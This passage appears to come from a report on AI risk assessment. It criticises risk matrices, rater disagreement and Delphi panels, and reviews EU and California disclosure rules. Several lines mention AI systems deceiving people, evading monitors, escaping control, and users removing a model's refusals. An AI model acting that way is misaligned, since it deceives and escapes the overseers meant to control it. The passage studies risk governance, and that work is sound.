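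Five of the 30 gave the worst category the lowest number, and the rest gave it the highest. This looks like a matter of taste, but it can change the ranking once someone multiplies the numbers. Suppose the benefits office compares letters that confuse claimants with errors that force claimants to make an extra visit:

| | Confusing letters | Extra visits | Worse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Almost certain, Negligible | Possible, Minor | |
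| Score if 5 is worst | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Extra visits |
| Score if 1 is worst | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Confusing letters |

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the width of the categories. The ranking was stable when the consequence scores were in ascending order, but otherwise small changes to the ranges could reorder the risks considerably. They found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk. They examined only how people built the 30 matrices, so their review doesn't show how many bad decisions the matrices caused.

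One of their examples puts every loss above $20 million in an open-ended top category, "catastrophic". A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, would get the same score as a loss of just over $20 million, though it is about 2,500 times as large.

The benefits office's matrix can also misrank risks of death. It rates a 60% chance of an accident that kills ten people as Likely and Catastrophic, which makes the risk Very high. It rates a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million as Rare and Catastrophic, which makes the risk only High. The expected number of deaths is 6 for the accident and 10,000 for the pandemic. The "global" category that Koessler and Schuett suggest would put the two in different severity categories.

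### Why multiplying ranks is unsound

Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity". Replacing them with 3 and 1 makes the multiplication possible but not meaningful. The ranking then depends on which numbers the office picks, as with the average ratings of the March and April letters.

For example, suppose the office numbers its categories 1 to 5. A Rare and Catastrophic risk scores 1 × 5 = 5, and an Unlikely and Moderate one scores 2 × 3 = 6. If it numbers them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the scores become 1 × 16 = 16 and 2 × 4 = 8, and the order reverses. If it starts from 0, the Rare and Catastrophic risk scores 0 × 4 = 0, as does every Rare risk, whatever its severity.

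Multiplication also produces many ties. The 25 cells of a 5×5 matrix have only 14 different products, and an almost certain nuisance gets the same score as a rare catastrophe, because 5 × 1 = 1 × 5. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers proton therapy for cancer, multiplies ranks for severity, occurrence and detectability. It acknowledges that averaging the scores of several raters isn't justified and that a higher product doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk. NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64 has the same weakness.

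People nevertheless read the product of a likelihood score and a severity score as an amount of risk. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, gives an example from the UK Civil Aviation Authority. The numbers in the authority's guidance imply that a remote chance of a hazardous event is twice as risky as an improbable chance of a major one.

Arithmetic on ranks can work if the steps between them have a known size, but multiplication may still be the wrong operation. Suppose each step on both axes is ten times the one below. A risk ranked 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity is then as large as one ranked 3 for both, because it is 100 times less likely and 100 times more severe. Adding the ranks correctly gives both risks a score of 6, but multiplying them gives 5 and 9, which wrongly places the second risk above the first.

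Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, including arithmetic on ranks. Four arise when people choose which factors to rate, eight when they rate them, four when they combine the ratings, six when they rank the results and two when they act on the ranking. The list is useful for checking a matrix, but it contains fewer than 24 separate problems specific to matrices. Several entries overlap, and Krisper accepts that some, such as overlooking an important factor or waiting years to learn whether a rating was right, also affect methods that use real quantities.

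### When there is no true probability

Identifying any of these reversals requires comparing the rating with a correct answer. With enough effort, the benefits office could find out how many claimants a faulty template affects. No such figure exists for a catastrophic loss of control, so nobody can show that a matrix has misplaced it. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues note in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021) that most published criticism concerns matrices with numerical axes and little of it deals with purely verbal ones.

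Pickering and Cowley (2010), in *Risk matrices*, reply that a verbal scale implies a numerical one. That is plausible for likelihood, since a word like "unlikely" must refer to some range of probabilities to mean anything, but less plausible for severity. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking harms from AI, assumes that people can agree that bodily harm is worse than losing money, and losing money worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. If it is right to assume no more than this, a matrix should show only the order of severity.

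Order alone can settle some comparisons. If one risk is at least as high as another on both axes, and higher on one, it should come first whatever numbers lie behind the ranks. Suppose that ratings fall evenly across a 5×5 grid, and that a tie on one axis means there is no difference on it. Two risks chosen at random then compare as follows:

| How the two risks compare | Share of pairs | What the ranks settle |
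|---|---|---|
| One is higher on both axes | 32% | Which comes first |
| They tie on one axis only | 32% | Which comes first |
| They share a cell | 4% | Nothing |
| One is likelier, the other more severe | 32% | Nothing without a trade-off |

The ranks show which risk is larger in 64% of the pairs. That is much better than Cox's figure of less than 10% because this test is easier. Cox wanted the matrix to be right about the underlying amounts, and two risks rated "Possible" could have probabilities of 11% and 49%. If ties may hide differences like that, the ranks show which risk is larger only for the 32% of pairs in the top row.

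Ranking the office's original four risks by likelihood and by severity is enough to order four of the six pairs. The other two pairs compare wrong advice with unchecked drafts and with a data leak. Wrong advice is more likely than either but less severe. The matrix puts unchecked drafts above wrong advice and gives the leak the same priority as wrong advice. Both results come from how the office coloured the cells before it had rated any risks, not from evidence about the risks.

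*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) argues that likelihood and outcome don't determine how much someone wants to avoid a risk, so the colours in any matrix have to represent that person's preferences. Wall considers the colours meaningless if someone else chose them. Wall's example is a US Army matrix whose scores fit a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.6 for consequence and 0.4 for likelihood. One step up in consequence therefore offsets one and a half steps down in likelihood. That trade-off might be sensible, but the army gave no reason for it.

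The calculation also assumes an even spread of risks, which understates how many pairs need a trade-off if severe risks are mostly rated unlikely and mild ones likely. In the extreme case, where every step up in severity comes with a step down in likelihood, the colours decide every comparison between risks in different cells. Cox's warning about negative correlation therefore still applies in a weaker form when no true probability exists. Nobody can say that the resulting order is wrong, but it reflects the preferences of whoever coloured the grid and very little about the risks.

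### What defenders say

Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, replies to Cox and to Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel point by point. He says that hardly anyone uses a 2×2 matrix and that organisations shouldn't multiply ranks at all. In his experience, lists of several hundred risks shrink to between 30 and 50 once someone merges the overlapping ones, so he argues that a 5×5 grid has enough cells. He also objects that some studies rate entries too vague for any method to rate properly, such as an oil-industry example that combines lost drilling fluid, well-control issues and a blowout.

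His advice against multiplying is sound, and following it removes the errors that come from scores. But a 5×5 grid ranks the template and the misread rule in the wrong order without any multiplication, even though both risks are precisely described. Cox's theorem is also not limited to 2×2 grids.

Talbot's reply about centring bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, is stronger. In a study of information-technology projects, Douglas Hubbard found that 75% of the scores on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. Critics see this as a habit that puts risks into even fewer cells. Talbot thinks it mostly reflects reality, since an organisation with many likely and disastrous risks wouldn't survive for long, and nobody bothers to record trivial ones. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. They would need scores for risks whose likelihood they already knew.

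Talbot also says that a matrix shouldn't decide where money goes. Under the ISO process, people decide that after the analysis and can consider costs and other evidence. That is good practice, but many organisations, including the US Department of Defense and the benefits office, attach rules directly to the colours, so a risk given the wrong colour can go to the wrong person.

Critics and defenders of risk matrices disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Talbot stresses that Cox asked people to use matrices with caution and explain the judgements in them, rather than calling for a ban. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, as long as the results inform decisions but don't determine them, but Krisper would avoid matrices altogether.

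### Repairs

Nijs Jan Duijm reviewed the criticisms in 2015 and recommended several changes, which Goerlandt and Reniers summarise in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (2016). A risk's priority should never fall when its likelihood or severity rises. The scales should be logarithmic, so that the matrix can cover both small and very large harms. Where possible, a continuous diagram should replace the cells, to remove the sudden jumps in priority at their edges.

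A point on a continuous diagram can suggest more certainty than the assessors have, so Duijm suggested drawing a box around the area where they believe the risk lies. At the benefits office, the box for unequal errors would span several rows, because nobody has tested the model in Somali. Other researchers mark each risk with the strength of the evidence behind it. In one scheme that Goerlandt and Reniers describe, uncertainty is high if the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, the assumptions are strong simplifications, or nobody understands the process well. Most catastrophic AI risks would meet all four conditions. Marking them as highly uncertain wouldn't help anyone rank them, but it would show readers that their positions are guesses, while the office's figure for wrong letters comes from a count.

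Logarithmic scales also confuse people. In two online experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland and colleagues found that a matrix didn't always work better than a short text. People understood a matrix better when its axis labels grew at the same rate as the quantities (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when the labels ran from 1 to 5. According to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the study, members of the public got 7 of 18 comparisons right with a typical matrix and 11 with a redesigned one. The UK government used the redesigned matrix in its 2020 National Risk Register. The group also found that colours bias decisions towards moving a risk into a cell of another colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

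A more thorough repair comes from weather forecasting. In many matrices, an assessor gives each hazard one severity and one likelihood. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, show how this can go wrong when severity categories exclude one another. Suppose forecasters warn the public only when at least one category has a probability of 10% or more. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain leads to no warning, while one with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse leads to a yellow warning. Yet the first forecast has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, including a 9% chance of extreme rain.

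Taggart and Wilke solve this by nesting the categories. In their example for Sydney, the columns are more than 100 mm of rain in 24 hours, more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm. The forecaster chooses a likelihood for every column, and the warning is set to the highest level among the chosen cells. The warning then can't become weaker when the weather becomes more likely or more severe. They also provide a way to score forecasters against what happens.

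The benefits office could apply the same idea to its data leak. It paired the 11.5% chance of any leak with identity theft, although some leaks lead to nothing worse than a stranger seeing a name. Suppose one leak in three leads to identity theft or worse:

| Severity of the leak | Likelihood in 12 months | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| At least Moderate | 11.5%, Possible | Medium |
| At least Major | 3.8%, Unlikely | Medium |
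| Catastrophic | Under 1%, Rare | High |

The leak is still rated High, but now because a violent former partner might track down a claimant, so hiding addresses matters more than helping victims of identity theft. However, the office would need a probability for each row, and it couldn't score its predictions as weather forecasters do, because they can check theirs against the rain every day, while the office may wait years for a leak.

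It would also have to reject part of Taggart and Wilke's method. Like Cox, they give the whole bottom row the lowest level, so a Rare catastrophe would never trigger a warning. They do this for a good reason. Extreme weather is always at least slightly possible, and a permanent warning would be useless to the public. But a High priority at the benefits office only creates duties for the director, which a city can sensibly keep in force for years.

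Adding rows would help if the office could tell which row each risk belongs in. It could divide Rare into one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and so on, and make only the lowest row green. For loss of control, nobody has evidence that would separate one in 1,000 from one in a million, so an AI company that added these rows would have to guess which one to use. It could instead set the priority of such risks by severity alone and say so next to the matrix. But every catastrophe anyone can describe would then get the same high priority, and the company would need another way to decide which to work on first.

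## How far assessors agree when they rate the same risk

A matrix can put risks in the wrong order even when every rating is accurate. The ratings can also depend on who gives them, just as two engineers may choose different central events for a bow tie diagram and two teams may answer the same checklist question differently.

### What readers take "very likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines the probability terms in its reports. "Very likely", for example, means more than 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these terms as the panel intends. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability the authors had in mind. One group got no definitions.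 A second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. The other two saw a range of percentages beside each term, either the panel's own range or a narrower one.

| Term | Panel's definition | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
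| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence didn't include a range, 53% of the estimates contradicted the panel's definitions, and 41% still did when it included one. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The separate table of definitions helped only a little. The volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities each term could mean. For the four terms above, these fitted the definitions 6% of the time without the table and 13.5% with it.

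The results for the two low terms may exaggerate the problem. Three of the six sentences that used them contained a double negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent, so some volunteers may have misread them. Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net report that in a later study in 24 countries, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions, even when they could see the figures. Budescu told them that some people may not have been able to set aside their own views about how probable the events were.

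In advice published by the IPCC (2016), Budescu proposed letting authors print a narrower range when their data justify it, such as "likely (65%–75%)". The 2009 experiment supports this, since the volunteers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges.

The benefits office prints percentages beside its likelihood terms, the format that worked best. It still can't assume that outsiders will read the terms correctly, because its "unlikely" covers 1% to just under 10%, which the climate panel would call "very unlikely". The experiments also tested only people who read a term. An assessor needs the same definition, but has to form a view of the risk before choosing a term.

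### Familiar hazards and scattered ratings

*Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) examined how people rate the hazards of public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attributed this variation to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom acknowledge. They concluded that a matrix used in this way may give an "artificial and even untrustworthy picture" of which hazards matter most.

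This counts against Talbot's expectation that independent teams will reach similar ratings if they define their risks and scales well. It doesn't refute his claim, which depends on how good the definitions are. But leisure hazards are a fairly easy case because most people have some experience of them, whereas few assessors have any experience of an AI system that evades its monitors.

### Raters of AI risks

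Little research measures how far people agree when they rate the same AI risk. The closest thing to a test of a risk matrix is *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists rated the same 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts and addiction. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings.

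Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It would be 1 if the raters agreed perfectly, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation was 0.16 for likelihood and 0.19 for severity.

The psychiatrists' ratings were closer than those figures suggest. Over all eight factors, they deviated by about half a point on average, which is close to the 0.44 average deviation from the mean when two raters agree and the third chooses the next step up or down. The correlation can be low even when ratings are this close, because it also falls when most answers get similar scores. But a single step can move a risk from Medium to High on the benefits office's matrix. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers that might encourage suicide,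 where a mistake could be fatal, than about answers on attention-deficit disorder.

The psychiatrists barely distinguished severity from likelihood, and their ratings on the two scales had a correlation of 0.91. If an assessor enters one overall impression on both axes, the matrix contains less information than it appears to. This matters most for rare catastrophes, which an assessor can place correctly only by rating severity and likelihood separately.

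Language models used as raters also have trouble agreeing. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) reports their agreement about risky medical answers using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was between 0.53 and 0.71 for risks that can be identified from explicit wording, such as a stated dose, but only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medication, which both require clinical judgement. For overall risk, it was 0.48. Even high agreement between models would be weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

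The best recent evidence on catastrophic risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, conducted between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how probable each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if nobody added safeguards.

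Saeri and colleagues report that the experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe. An average can hide such disagreement, since an average of 10% can mean that everyone said 10% or that half said 0% and half said 20%. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 26%. That interval shows how precisely the survey estimated the average, and individual experts could be much further apart. The experts also had different priorities. Each named up to three risks that worried them most, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 27% of the lists.

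### Why assessors disagree

Assessors may have different events in mind. In the survey, one expert discussed a medical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so causes them to miss out on transplants. The expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths, or only the deaths in excess of those that would occur if doctors relied on an expensive blood test, which the same patients might not get. Telling assessors which comparison to make would remove this disagreement. The survey's severity scale also needed better definitions. Its "severe" losses ended at $10 billion and its "catastrophic" losses began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss had no category.

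Assessors may also disagree because they know different things or draw different conclusions from the same facts. Some of the experts thought researchers had already demonstrated that AI systems can deceive people, and feared that systems with goals of their own could do rapid, catastrophic damage. Others thought that current systems have no real goals. All of them had the same definition of the risk, so a clearer one would not have settled the argument. Sharing evidence or running new tests may help.

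Some disagreements are about values. The psychiatrists rated, among other factors, whether a chatbot made its limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 and explained in an interview that a good score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. A more detailed scale could make them choose the same number, but only because its author had decided whose standard to use. Similarly, the survey's scale put a million deaths on the same level as permanent authoritarian rule, so experts who followed it would have rated the two equally even if they disagreed with the comparison.

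Finally, assessors may want a particular answer. Krisper describes a method for rating car hazards in which lowering a borderline rating by one step can halve the development effort. Its scale for exposure to a hazard measures either how often a situation arises or how long it lasts, and an engineer can change the score entirely by switching between the two.

The benefits office's data leak is a similar borderline case. If the head of IT put each of its three causes at 3.4% a year instead of 4%, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 11.5% to 9.9%. The priority would drop from High to Medium, and the director would no longer have to sign. Nobody could show that 3.4% was wrong. A manager who wants money for a new security system has a motive to rate the risk higher. Precise definitions make it harder to adjust ratings like this when there is something to count, but when the rating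 is a guess, the office would do better to ask someone who gains nothing from either answer. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI teams adjust their ratings to suit their own interests.

### The Delphi technique

The Delphi technique is a way to collect judgements from a group without letting its most senior or talkative members dominate. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend it to AI companies, partly because it combines different viewpoints and people can take part remotely and anonymously. It usually works like this:

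1. A facilitator chooses the panel and writes questions that specify the event, the period and the scale.
2. Each member answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The facilitator shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
4. Each member keeps or changes their answer, and explains why.
5. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is over. Most studies have two to four rounds.

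Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, a month apart. In the later ones, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers along with comments and summaries, at least some of which an AI system had written. Their own previous answers were already filled in, which saved time but also made it easiest to change nothing. By the end, 58 of the 272 experts had dropped out. A panel can look more united than it was if the people who leave are the ones who disagree.

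Measured agreement also depends on the rule for declaring consensus. For questions about who is vulnerable to each risk, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one step of the median and more than 60% to be on it, although their supplement gives the second figure as 50%. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule may explain part of this difference. If the median is the top step, about half of the answers or more must be on that step, so the second condition is already nearly met, but a median in the middle of the scale doesn't require so many answers to be on it.

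In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi and found that Delphi panels were usually more accurate than ordinary discussion groups or the plain average of separate opinions, but not consistently more accurate than other structured methods. Researchers could score those panels because the answers were already known or soon would be. Nobody can score the AI survey's five-year estimates until 2030. Even then, one catastrophe or none would be weak evidence of whether 10% had been a good estimate.

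Saeri and colleagues point out that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They describe their averages as within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, which is a loose match because a factor of ten can separate Unlikely from Likely on the benefits office's matrix. A second Delphi panel with similar members might reproduce the first panel's answers, including any bias the two panels share.

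### One cell or the whole spread

Suppose the benefits office runs two Delphi rounds on the risk that the model makes more errors for claimants who write in Somali. Five people take part:

| Rater | First rating | Reason | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Unlikely, Moderate: **Medium** | The supplier found no gap in five other languages | Likely, Moderate: **High** |
| Head of casework | Possible, Moderate: **Medium** | Nobody has tested Somali | Likely, Moderate: **High** |
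| Caseworker who speaks Somali | Almost certain, Moderate: **High** | She found errors in 6 of her last 20 Somali drafts | Almost certain, Moderate: **High** |
| City lawyer | Possible, Major: **High** | Worse service for one group may be illegal | Likely, Major: **Very high** |
| Charity worker | Likely, Major: **Very high** | People who keep getting wrong letters stop claiming | Likely, Major: **Very high** |

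The caseworker's evidence changes three people's minds about likelihood. If Somali drafts had the model's usual five errors per 100, the chance of her finding errors in six or more of 20 drafts would be less than 1 in 1,000. But nobody changes their mind about severity. Three raters count only the money that claimants lose, in line with the office's severity table, while the lawyer and the charity worker think unequal treatment is a serious harm in itself.

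If the office recorded only the middle rating on each axis, the entry would be Likely and Moderate, which gives a risk rating of High. The director would sign, and the model would keep drafting Somali letters. The full set of ratings shows that two of the five people chose Very high, a rating that would switch that function off under the office's rules. It also shows that testing more letters wouldn't resolve the disagreement about severity.

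Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for a similar reason. When one psychiatrist gives a 4 for principled reasons and another gives a 2, the average of 3 represents neither view. Averaging makes more sense when people estimate the same quantity and make independent errors, which tend to cancel out, but it still loses information. In the Saeri and colleagues survey, dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers both had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%.

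One reason to prefer a single cell is that staff need to know whether the model is on or off, and a director who sees five ratings can pick the most convenient one. Dissent can also expose people. Everyone on a panel of five will know who reads Somali, so the facilitator can't really keep the caseworker's answer anonymous. A narrow spread can also be falsely reassuring. If the office had asked only the engineer and the head of casework, it would have recorded two ratings of Medium and no disagreement about the priority.

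The office can deal with most of this by keeping one cell for deciding what to do and recording the individual ratings and reasons beside it, without names. If two or more raters choose a higher priority, the office could require the director to follow the rule for that priority or explain in writing why not. In this case, the director could stop the model from drafting Somali letters until someone has tested a few hundred of them, and ask the city council to decide how much weight to give unequal service.

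## What the records let regulators and the public see

If the benefits office keeps all five ratings of its Somali letters and the reasons for them, an auditor can find out two years later why the model went on drafting those letters, or why the director stopped it, which the word "High" alone wouldn't show.

### What an outsider can check

Outside readers of a risk assessment usually want to know which risks the team considered, who judged them, what evidence they used, and what rule connected the rating to the decision. A completed map, checklist or matrix shows only some of this.

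| Record | What an outsider can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bow tie | Which causes, consequences and safeguards the team considered | Causes the team discussed and left out; whether anyone has tested the safeguards |
| Checklist | What the team answered, who signed and what each answer required | Why some questions carry more points; answers the team changed before signing |
| Risk matrix | The rating, the definitions behind it and the rule for that priority | Who chose the colours; ratings the group discarded; who disagreed |

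Suppose the office publishes this entry: "Data leak: Unlikely, Major, Medium. Accepted by the head of casework, 3 March." Anyone with the office's matrix can confirm that Unlikely and Major gives Medium, and that the head of casework may accept a Medium risk. But the entry doesn't show that the risk was High until the head of IT lowered the estimate for each cause from 4% a year to 3.4%. An auditor who saw both versions could ask what the head of IT had learned in between.

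A record can leave out evidence in the same way. The office could truthfully write that its rating for unequal errors relies on the supplier's tests in five languages, without mentioning that a caseworker found errors in 6 of her last 20 Somali drafts. Publishing the record doesn't solve this alone. Canada's federal departments publish the results of their questionnaires, but readers can't see which other answers a team considered.

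### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause. The 2025 code of practice gives these companies a voluntary way to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's section on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits each company to identify a model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process. Every assessment must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations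 or powerful decision-makers.

Measure 3.4 of the code lets companies express their estimates of probability and severity as anything from a single word to a probability distribution. If one company reported a "moderate" risk and another a 1% to 3% chance of €10 billion in damage, an official could not tell which risk was larger.

Measure 4.1 covers the criteria for accepting a risk. For each of the four risks, the company has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable. Because the tiers can be based on capabilities alone, a company can comply without stating what probability of a given number of deaths it would accept.

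When the company applies its criteria, it must leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model improves after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not bring out everything the model can do.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because users get round them or switch them off.

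The code requires only an "appropriate" margin and gives no figure. In an invented example, a company sets its limit at completing 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its testers measure a model at 48%. The company thinks better prompts could add 8 percentage points and planned updates another 10, which puts the model over the limit at 66%. An official can dispute the measured score and both estimates.

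The calculation can't be done on a scale of words. If the limit is "high" and the company rates the risk "moderate", it has left a margin of one step, but it can't show that one step is enough.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to give its reasons for proceeding in a Model Report. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe how it made the decision, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The last of these may be the most useful to an outsider. For example, a company might argue that its model is safe because an expert would need several weeks to remove its refusals. If someone then publishes a way to do it in an afternoon, anyone who has read the report can see that the argument has failed, without having to evaluate the model themselves. The code then requires the company to update the report.

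The code also addresses some of the gaps in the table. A company has to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only the flattering ones. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. But the change log starts only after the company has approved a first version, so it wouldn't show that someone had lowered a figure in a draft. The company also doesn't have to include individual ratings or internal disagreements. It does have to keep track of its key decisions in case the regulator asks, and an official could use that to look for dissent.

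### Who reads the reports

The company must send the Model Report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. The report must be unredacted unless national-security law requires redactions. The company may send the full report up to 15 working days late if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. It doesn't have to wait for the office to approve the release. For its most capable models, it normally has to send an update at least every six months.

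The public sees much less than regulators do. Companies have to publish summaries of their reports and of their general safety frameworks (the policies that explain how they manage catastrophic risks) only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a company could argue that a summary isn't needed. Companies that do publish summaries may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

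Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these companies. It can demand information, request access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says the AI Office still prefers to start with technical talks with companies and may use the new powers where talks are not enough. Some observers want a firmer approach. The Digital SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology firms, complained that Europe had met an autonomous AI intrusion with "silence" days before the powers took effect (quoted in Tech Policy Press).

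### California's SB 53

California gives the public a bigger role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The resulting law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The table compares SB 53 with the EU code, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

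| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four listed risks and any other systemic risk the company identifies | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons, crimes by an unsupervised model or a model escaping control |
| Acceptance | The company sets and justifies criteria, with a safety margin | The company describes the capability thresholds it uses |
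| What the regulator receives | The full framework and Model Report | Incident reports and summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models |
| What the public receives | Summaries, where necessary, with removals | The framework, and summaries of the risk assessments and their results, with redactions |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

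European officials automatically see more than Californian officials do, but the public is entitled to see more in California. The exception is the risk from models that a company uses only internally. Companies send summaries of that risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

Under SB 53, a company can also be fined for breaking its own framework. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of doing this when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the rating. It argued that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's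 founder, Tyler Johnston, also pointed out how little the law demands, saying that a company can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", provided it follows the plan and is honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but the group's accusation is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company can break a commitment to pause development at a stated test score but not a statement that it "may consider" pausing. SB 53 counters this slightly by requiring a company to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, so readers at least learn when it weakens a promise.

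New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Congress could still override state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, not yet formally introduced at the time, that would block state laws on AI model development for three years. California's first annual summary of safety incidents is due from 1 January 2027. It will combine the incidents and omit names, so readers may not be able to connect an incident to the framework that should have prevented it.

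### Grading the frameworks

Some outsiders have tried to judge companies by these documents. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

| Part of the framework | What the criteria cover | Median score | Best of all companies combined |
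|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Known risks, unknown risks and how each could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | How much risk the company accepts and how it measures this | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Safeguards, and monitoring of whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Who decides, who challenges and audits decisions, and what the company discloses | 20% | 75% |
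| **Overall** | | **18%** | **54%** |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. It would score three times the median, which weakens the excuse that better commitments are impractical. The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can adopt audit committees and risk officers from other industries but have to develop methods for analysing AI risk themselves.

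Most of the companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. To address loss of control, the companies typically described research they hoped to do, not safeguards. Several judged their risks relative to those of competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking any commitment. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions with no clear justification. They concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

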